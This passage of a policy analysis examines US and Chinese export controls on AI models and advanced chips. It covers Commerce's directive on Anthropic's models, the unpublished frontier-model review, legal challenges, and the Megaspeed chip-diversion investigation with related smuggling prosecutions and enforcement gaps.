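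That reasoning applies better to some of the model's answers than to access in general. For example, a Canadian employee who asks the model to shorten a contract receives no controlled technology. Mayer Brown add that the EAR define technology in relation to an item it helps develop, produce or use, and that Commerce did not identify one. They know of no earlier case in which Commerce treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

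Commerce's own record also counts against it. BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services were generally not exports, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick signed the letter. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But they call it unprecedented to use that worry to justify a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. Section 4817 provides for public comment when the government identifies an emerging technology, but the letter went to one company and gave the public no chance to comment.

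A narrower order might have had a stronger legal basis. BIS can restrict what US persons do to support foreign military intelligence, even if they export nothing. It could have ordered Anthropic to refuse service to named intelligence agencies and their front companies without treating a chat session as an export. That power would not obviously justify cutting off service to a law firm's staff in Toronto.

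Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the directive soon afterwards, which left the court little to prohibit, so the dispute may end without a ruling. BIS's November rule relies on authority over physical goods, which is legally safer, and leaves open whether officials could send another letter like the one in June.

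### A ban on persons without a way to identify them

The directive depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic did not know. An email address and a payment card don't establish nationality, and an IP address shows at most where somebody is. The legal test is even harder to apply, because the EAR's definition of "foreign person" does not cover permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum in the United States. A passport check would therefore wrongly exclude a French citizen with a green card.

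Business accounts make it harder to identify foreign users. An American hospital might have one contract with the developer and 4,000 employees who use the model through the hospital's software. Only the hospital could find out which employees were foreign persons, and it would have to avoid unlawful discrimination when it asked. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export-control checks discriminated against workers who were not citizens.

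If a developer had a million users, 300,000 of them foreign persons, and its checks caught 99 percent of those foreign persons, 3,000 would still gain access, and each case could be an unlicensed export. A company responsible for every such case has a strong reason to block all users. By contrast, when BIS regulated data centres in November, it gave existing operators 90 days to obtain licences.

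More time would have helped Anthropic, since banks manage to identify millions of customers, but Commerce dealt with the problem in June by dropping the nationality test. The second letter cleared whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was dealing with. A developer can do that for a short list of institutions much more easily than it can establish every user's immigration status.

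### What developers check themselves

Developers had started restricting who they sell to before any government required it. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in places where it doesn't sell, such as China, regardless of where the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. OFAC's ownership test is similar but applies at 50 percent or more.

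This policy would bar the first tenant of the Singapore data centre, which has a Chinese parent. The Malaysian firm would meet the ownership rule. It would break Anthropic's terms only if it let its Chinese client use the account, and the firm's share register does not list that client.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. Someone must present a government identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open accounts in bulk. The check establishes who signed up, but not who owns the organisation or who will use the account later.

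Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got past its controls with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. Anthropic found them by comparing patterns across accounts, but by then the developers already had the answers, which closing accounts cannot recover.

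The strictest programmes admit only chosen customers. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, technology companies and the US government under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Mondaq. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. With so few customers, a developer can speak to each one, agree on how they will use the model and monitor what they do with it. But a small hospital that runs the same vulnerable software as a large bank may have to wait for protection.

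All of these are private rules. A customer that lies about its owners loses its account and may owe damages, but it has not necessarily broken an export law. A developer can also drop its rules when a competitor takes the customers that the developer turned away.

### Officials begin to choose the customers

By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest AI models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

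The formal basis is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which the government identifies through classified tests. A developer can give officials up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with trusted partners, and public release usually comes later, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing.

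Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It covers closed models that developers submit voluntarily and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising other Axios reporting, adds that the models sit in secure environments during review and that the developer's employees face limits on using them.

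The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages after the group Protect Democracy sued for records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed little. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

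On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no developer could treat such a request as voluntary two weeks after Commerce had shut down Anthropic's models. The think tank is a steady critic of the administration, but it concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the unpublished standards and the lack of any appeal.

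The framework reverses the usual counterparty check for a developer, because the trusted-partner list names the companies it may serve, whereas the Entity List names those a seller must refuse. The Entity List is public, but nobody has published the criteria for joining the partner list, which has about 100 organisations by De Mooy's count. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America. A company that BIS puts on the Entity List can petition a committee, but one missing from the partner list has no published procedure to use and may not know whether anyone considered it.

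An informal request also affected Britain, a US ally. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October.

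The tests could reasonably be kept secret, since a published hacking test would help hackers. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined published thresholds with classified methods. Encryption rules stated key lengths in bits, and chip rules state performance limits, so a company could work out its duties without seeing the intelligence behind the thresholds.

### China's Announcement No. 48

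On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

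These thresholds are not yet law. Comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries have not issued the final catalogue. The draft sets alternative triggers for the core technology of large models, which includes weights, important intermediate copies, source code and training methods. The triggers include training with at least 10^26 operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, or a level of ability that counts as leading worldwide. The compute trigger is almost the same as the one BIS deleted a month later.

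Under the draft, China would also ban exports of models trained on what its law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. Models trained on "important data", one level down, would need a licence unless that data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer met several other conditions. If the share is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, a developer with ten trillion tokens of training data could include ten billion tokens of important data and stay within the limit.

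A separate duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal, even if the export had already begun. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the deals covered as a transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for use abroad, a change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China, and anything else the Commerce Ministry specifies. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is buying Chinese model technology, though it is not an export licence. BIS lacks such a record for American models.

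According to answers China's Ministry of Commerce gave reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the final catalogue would treat each way of supplying a model according to whether it moves restricted technology out of China.

| How a Chinese developer supplies a restricted model | Duty to register, in force now | Draft catalogue, once final |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API, website or app | Apparently none | Outside the control |
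| It licenses the weights to a foreign company | Yes | Licence needed |
| It runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Unclear | Automatic licence |
| It publishes the weights for the first time | Unclear | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Apparently none | Outside the control |

China's draft therefore treats hosted access as BIS did in 2009, which is the opposite of how Commerce treated it in June 2026. To supply the Singapore operator with the weights of a closed Chinese model covered by the announcement, the developer would have to register the operator's name today and might need a licence next year. Neither requirement would apply if the operator only bought access through an API. Chinese officials may simply be protecting a growing export business, but a company can also apply the distinction between weights and hosted access without knowing its users' nationality.

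### Published weights have no buyer

A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download cannot name a recipient on the registration form. Every duty in this field has the same difficulty with open models, because the developer makes no sale, signs up no customer and usually learns nothing about the people who copy the file. A download site can require a name and an affiliation, but one person who is approved can share the file with everyone else, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

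Supporters of controls argue that the law should apply before publication. A developer that posts a dangerous model knows that companies on the Entity List will be able to download it, so it would be odd to require a licence to sell the model to one of them but not to let all of them download it for free. Publication also can't be undone, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so if regulators need to stop a model from spreading, they have to act while one company still holds the only copy.

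Defenders of open models reply that requiring a licence to publish weights would burden thousands of lawful users in order to stop a few barred ones, who may be able to get something similar elsewhere. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, and an American licensing rule would not stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing. Open weights also let a hospital or a university run a model without depending on a supplier whose service can be switched off by a 90-minute order.

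Blocking publication of a new model achieves little if existing open models can already do the same harm. BIS applied this reasoning in its 2025 rule, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. There would be a much stronger case for restricting a model that was far better than others at designing pathogens, but no published American rule now requires its developer to get permission before posting it.

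Governments can still impose duties on companies that run open models. The administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. It also considered using the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed parties. That list is poorly suited to open models because downloading a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot has already published sends nothing to Moonshot.

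### Is a model speech?

American law protects speech more strongly than most other countries' laws, and courts have applied that protection to computer code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce Department officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code without a licence but needed one to put similar programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence rule was valid.

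A developer could build on *Junger* by arguing that researchers publish weights, like source code, so that others can examine and improve them. A rule requiring the developer to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. The government would have to explain why less drastic measures, such as controls on chips or penalties for misuse, were not enough. Secret criteria like those of the federal framework would make the rule harder to defend, because courts generally require clear standards when officials license speech.

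The government would answer that people can read source code, whereas weights are numbers that convey almost nothing to a person until a machine runs them. Even for readable code, courts allow restrictions aimed at what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. Since 2020, BIS has also required a licence to post certain files that let a machine make the main part of a gun, although such files would otherwise count as published.

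The government probably has the stronger case when defending a narrow rule about a model's demonstrated ability, such as writing exploits for power stations, but the developer probably has the stronger case against a general duty to get permission before publishing large models. No appeals court appears to have decided the question for model weights.

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a user in Singapore could not easily challenge the loss of hosted access to Fable 5. Foreign residents of the United States do have such rights, and the June directive applied to them too. Americans also have some right to receive information, which the court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law that held back foreign political mail. An American customer who lost access might rely on that case, but Commerce would reply that it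 had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone.

### The exemption for informational materials

The President may not use IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress added this limit in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

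In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to ban the video app TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which users exchange on the app. Congress later passed a separate law to force a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

There is a reasonable argument that the exemption's text covers open models, because its list of examples isn't complete, the format doesn't matter, and weights are information in a file. The counterargument is that every listed example is something a person reads, watches or hears, while a model does work for its user. OFAC's regulations also exclude works that don't yet exist when the parties make their deal. That would rule out most hosted access, since a model generates each answer after the customer asks. The regulations also exclude software subject to the EAR, but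 this may not affect published weights, which are generally outside the EAR.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials restricts only powers under that act. Commerce based the June directive on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause, so Anthropic could not have relied on the exemption. But Commerce has considered using its powers over technology supply chains to keep Chinese open models out of the United States, according to Axios. Those powers rest on IEEPA, so an American company that had downloaded Kimi K3 could argue against such a ban, as TikTok's users did, that it had imported informational materials.

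## Detection and punishment of diverted chip sales

Between 2023 and 2026, Nvidia, BIS and the Singapore police examined the same customer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. No prosecutor has announced charges against the company, and nobody has publicly accounted for all of its chips. The case is a better test of customer checks than most because the dates of many steps are now public.

### Who owned Megaspeed, and who ran it?

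Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming business, and was renamed in March 2023. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, took control that year. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* reports that her British Virgin Islands company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore owner on 10 November 2023, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner four days later. BIS's headquarters test for advanced chips took effect on 17 November. If the gaming company had still owned Megaspeed, sellers would have needed a licence to supply it. The dates are consistent with either an attempt to complete the sale before the test took effect or an ordinary sale.

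The new owner, Swiftdata, was only a few weeks old. The only officers either company lists are two Singapore citizens, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Alice Huang officially stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. A seller that searched the company register in 2024 would have found no Chinese owner and would have been misled about who ran the company.

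Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. It bought around $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. In January 2024 it agreed to rent computing power to a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, and its imports into Malaysia and Indonesia began in June, the month Alibaba paid. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* cites a CNN finding that Alibaba also funded Megaspeed, though the amount and any shareholding are unknown. The US government allowed such rentals at the time. However, some of these chips might have needed a licence all along under the reading of the headquarters test that BIS announced in November 2026.

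### Unopened boxes

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to a New York Times report retold in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. American officials feared that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspector left, and reportedly raised this with Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities. Singapore's government, however, says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025.

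In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that it did so because its staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box. On 24 June BIS agents carried out a voluntary inspection of Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police.

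Nvidia did not disclose the block that autumn. In October 2025 it said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the products, and that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. The next month Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. That is almost 80 times the number of B300s that now triggers the November 2026 rule's licence requirement when restricted-country companies use them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has testified that Nvidia may not have told its assemblers about the block.

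Bloomberg then compared trade records with what Nvidia had told the government it saw in Megaspeed's data centres, and found that the subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had reported. Nvidia visited separate warehouses and confirmed that they held boards of the missing type, but an Nvidia official declined to say how many.

### What has been established

On 23 November 2026 BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata and the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would later do so. BIS can list a company on that ground without finding that any chip reached China. Eastland and Diaz also identify one of the seven as a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba,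 which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the BIS notice blacklisting Megaspeed would stop it from buying AI chips. The notice omitted a footnote that BIS often uses to extend a listing to goods made abroad, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that its general rule on advanced chips already covers them wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* also says the rule covers advanced chips, so the omission matters mainly for less powerful ones.

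The listing came 17 months after Nvidia itself blocked the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that other departments had wanted it for months but that Commerce "has the pen". Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, but a majority of the committee can add a company, so the other departments could in principle have outvoted it. President Trump defended the Commerce Secretary as careful not to upset China.

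Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and argued in a statement, reproduced in NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*, that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. But BIS has not cleared it, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation continues. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the purchase of servers. But they concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, and they warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

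The most serious allegation is Bloomberg's report that companies linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. Bloomberg relied on filings with Chinese regulators, but no court has tested them.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he thought the company had sold no restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That would not be enough to show compliance with the EAR, since a seller can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing that it is happening.

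### Which check should have caught it?

Nvidia had substantial information about Megaspeed in November 2023. Its approval process covered the company's engineering ability, financing, land and power, and customer commitments, in this case Alibaba's. A careful bank dealing with a company that had no revenue, a parent a few weeks old and plans to spend billions would have asked where the money came from and who controlled the company. Honest answers would probably not have barred the sale, because renting to Alibaba was lawful, but they would have given Nvidia a reason to count the chips after delivery.

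That count should have come in autumn 2024. If American officials did tell Nvidia about the boxes, it had a red flag to resolve before it approved more sales. The boxes alone were weak evidence, as Jensen Huang testified that data centres often leave servers packed for weeks or months. Opening the boxes and matching serial numbers against shipping records would have settled the matter at little expense. Instead, Megaspeed bought more in spring 2025, hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline.

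Another warning was that most of the chips came through the American arm of a Chinese company that Washington had penalised for supplying the Chinese military, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, another retelling of the New York Times report. Reporters who visited addresses connected with Megaspeed found a quiet office in Singapore and a run-down shop outside Kuala Lumpur. Jensen Huang has testified that he began a relationship with Alice Huang in the second half of 2024 and did not report it to Nvidia's board. A compliance department that knew of the relationship should have kept him out of every decision about her company.

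The November 2025 shipments are the hardest to excuse because Nvidia could have stopped them without an investigation. It had already decided not to supply Megaspeed and only had to give its assemblers the name. Nvidia says it refuses an assembler's sale if the assembler identifies a blocked company as the buyer, but an assembler that has not seen the list of blocked companies has no reason to mention the buyer. BIS had inspected Megaspeed in June and could also have intervened by sending Nvidia and each assembler an is-informed letter, without waiting for the committee to vote.

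### Restricted chips at Chinese universities

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases, which show where some restricted chips end up. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two Nvidia H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Reuters found the purchase in a review of 26 procurement and corporate records, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*.

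The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent restricted Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. One cost 441,700 yuan for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s. If the server ran all the time, that was about $1.50 per chip-hour, a price that could include little markup for smuggling.

These records show who received the chips but not how the recipients obtained them. BIS has licensed some H200 sales to China since January 2026, so a supplier could have imported the two chips lawfully and then resold them to a buyer the licence excluded. Licensed imports are a less likely explanation for the server rentals, two of which the university arranged that same month. The records do not show where the servers are.

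The pattern also predates the present dispute. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that Reuters reviewed tenders completed between November 2023 and February 2024 and identified ten Chinese buyers of servers with restricted chips, supplied by 11 little-known retailers. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions. Chinese law does not prohibit these purchases, so the buyers had no reason to hide the tenders.

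### Prosecutions and settlements

US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which draws on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, in March 2026. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in 2025. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

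| Case | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men charged at first |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design software for a Chinese military university | Guilty plea, $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported and 50 H200s stopped | Four people charged |
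| Hao Global, December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or intended for export | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chip-making machines for the Chinese foundry SMIC | $252 million penalty |
| Super Micro employees and associate, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly sent to China | Three people charged |

In most of the smuggling cases, someone allegedly lied about the end user by inventing a customer or relabelling the goods. Officials usually learned of the lie from shipping records, payments or informants, and much less often from a seller's customer checks.

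The two corporate settlements, by contrast, involved known buyers. Applied Materials sent machines to its Korean subsidiary, which passed them on to SMIC, a customer it knew well. Some of Cadence's staff in China also knew whom they were supplying. Both companies paid large sums because their own files showed who the buyer was and they had the money. Neither sold finished AI chips. TSMC made AI silicon that reached Huawei through another customer, but no penalty has been announced.

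The Commerce Department claims that its penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A few very large settlements can produce such an increase, so it is weak evidence that a typical violator is more likely to be caught.

### How many chips, and how many inspectors?

American officials' figure of more than 115,000 smuggled processors comes from press reports and has no published method. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. They extrapolated from scattered public evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and allowed for unreported smuggling. The range is wide because so little of the trade is observable.

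The Hao Global and Super Micro court cases suggest that prosecutors have reached roughly a fifth of the officials' total, or about 21,000 chips, assuming $250,000 for an eight-chip server. The share would be far higher if all $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China. The true share could also be much lower, because the officials' total excludes smuggling they missed.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to look for diverted chips. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. They check every kind of controlled product, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment. Since 2022 BIS has threatened to restrict companies whose governments block a check for 60 days, and to move them to the Entity List after another 60 days.

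An inspector who gets in sees the site only on the day of the visit. At Megaspeed, an inspector would have needed a complete list of deliveries, including those from assemblers, and access to every warehouse.

### When does a fine deter?

The maximum civil penalty for a large sale is twice its value. Suppose a seller earns a profit margin *m* on a sale worth *V* and has a probability *p* of paying the maximum penalty. It gains *mV* from the sale and expects to lose 2*pV*, so the fine deters it only if *p* is greater than *m*/2.

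A chip maker with a 75 percent margin gains $750,000 on a $1 million sale, so the chance of punishment would have to exceed 37.5 percent to deter it. A distributor with a 6 percent margin gains $60,000 on the same sale, so a chance of just over 3 percent is enough. By this arithmetic, the same law deters the distributor much more effectively than the chip maker.

That comparison is misleading when chips are scarce. If the maker can sell the same chips to a lawful customer at the same price, it gains nothing from the forbidden sale, and even a tiny risk should deter it. The 75 percent margin matters only when the maker has chips it couldn't otherwise sell. A distributor whose lawful customers can't get finance, or a smuggler who can charge double in China, may have more to gain.

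Actual fines are also often below the maximum. Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its sales, but Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over roughly $1.1 billion of hard drive sales, or 27 percent of their value. At that rate, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 92 percent to deter a seller with a 25 percent margin. Self-reporting and cooperation reduce penalties further under OFAC's and BIS's penalty tables. Delay also lowers the real cost of a fine. If the seller pays four years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money, a fine of twice the sale value costs only 1.37 times that value today, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the chip maker rises from 37.5 to 55 percent.

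The *p* in the formula is the chance that this seller is penalized, which can be much smaller than the chance that officials discover the diversion. Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters in 2024 that the government would presumably find it hard to pursue a manufacturer that had done sufficient due diligence. A chip maker several sales away from the smuggler may therefore face almost no risk of a penalty, even when investigators find its chips in China.

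The law is a stronger deterrent than the formula implies, because the formula also omits other sanctions. A wilful violator can go to prison, and BIS can ban a company from exporting. A distributor that depends on Nvidia's products would lose more from having its supply cut off than from any fine on one sale. Neither a supply cutoff nor a fine would deter a shell company that its owners plan to abandon. Penalties also cannot deter a seller that honestly does not know it is supplying a smuggler; they can only make it check more carefully.

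### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, the Ministry of Home Affairs confirms in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it does prosecute people for lying about who will receive the goods. In February 2025 the police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip and charged three men with fraud. Two allegedly assured a server supplier that the goods would go only to authorised end users, and the third allegedly named a false end user, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By November 2026 four people faced charges in the case.

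An end-user statement can therefore be useful even if the buyer lies in it and deceives the seller, because the lie is an offence that local police can pursue under their own law. They can't pursue that offence if the distributor never asks for a statement.

Cooperation between Singapore and the United States has failed in both directions. In July 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help in getting information from Super Micro for its investigations, including the one into Megaspeed. It repeated the request several times from September and said the information it received was limited. Singapore's police also could not trace the servers into Malaysia without Malaysian help. American officials may have suspected Megaspeed in September 2024. Singapore says it heard of their suspicions only nine months later, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Washington had warned it.

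Malaysia wants to keep its data-centre industry and has resisted some American controls. In July 2025 it lobbied against a planned US rule on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, and Washington then shelved the rule. The same month, Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Its trade minister has since announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two figures would be a useful check, because if a data centre imports 10,000 chips but uses almost no electricity, the chips are either uninstalled or elsewhere.

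### When obeying American law breaks Chinese law

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies and individuals from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese parties. A Chinese company that loses business because someone carried out such a measure can sue in a Chinese court. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who followed BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking this law.

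The Singapore data-centre operator could face both laws at once. If it ends the first tenant's lease because BIS refuses a licence, the tenant's parent might sue it in China. An operator with no assets or staff there could ignore a judgment against it, but a multinational with a Chinese factory could not. The multinational's lawyers may therefore advise it to give a commercial reason when it refuses a customer, which makes refusals harder for BIS to count and deprives other sellers of a warning.

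China's Data Security Law of 2021 also restricts evidence, by barring anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. An American exporter may therefore be unable to give BIS its Chinese customer's records, even if it has a contractual right to them. Privacy laws elsewhere are usually milder and tend to let a data centre identify its corporate tenants, though it may need a legal basis for passing on the names and passport details of the tenants' owners. The operator can deal with much of this in its contracts by telling tenants at the start that it may share their details with suppliers and regulators.

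### Asking a chip where it is

A location check can avoid some of these obstacles because it depends less on what the customer says. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a computer in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond.

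A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, another machine in Singapore could answer for it. A slow network can make an honest chip fail the test, so a failure should lead to an inspection before anyone treats it as a violation.

The location check does not work on a chip in a box or on a machine cut off from the internet. At Megaspeed, the lack of reports from thousands of chips months after delivery would have been the warning. Nvidia could have compared its delivery records with the chips that had reported and asked to see the rest. The chips' locations would not have shown whom Megaspeed was working for, which was also in question.

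The Chip Security Act would require location checks and make chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under such a duty, Nvidia would have had to decide in June 2025 whether to report a customer that kept inspectors away from its boxes.

The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.
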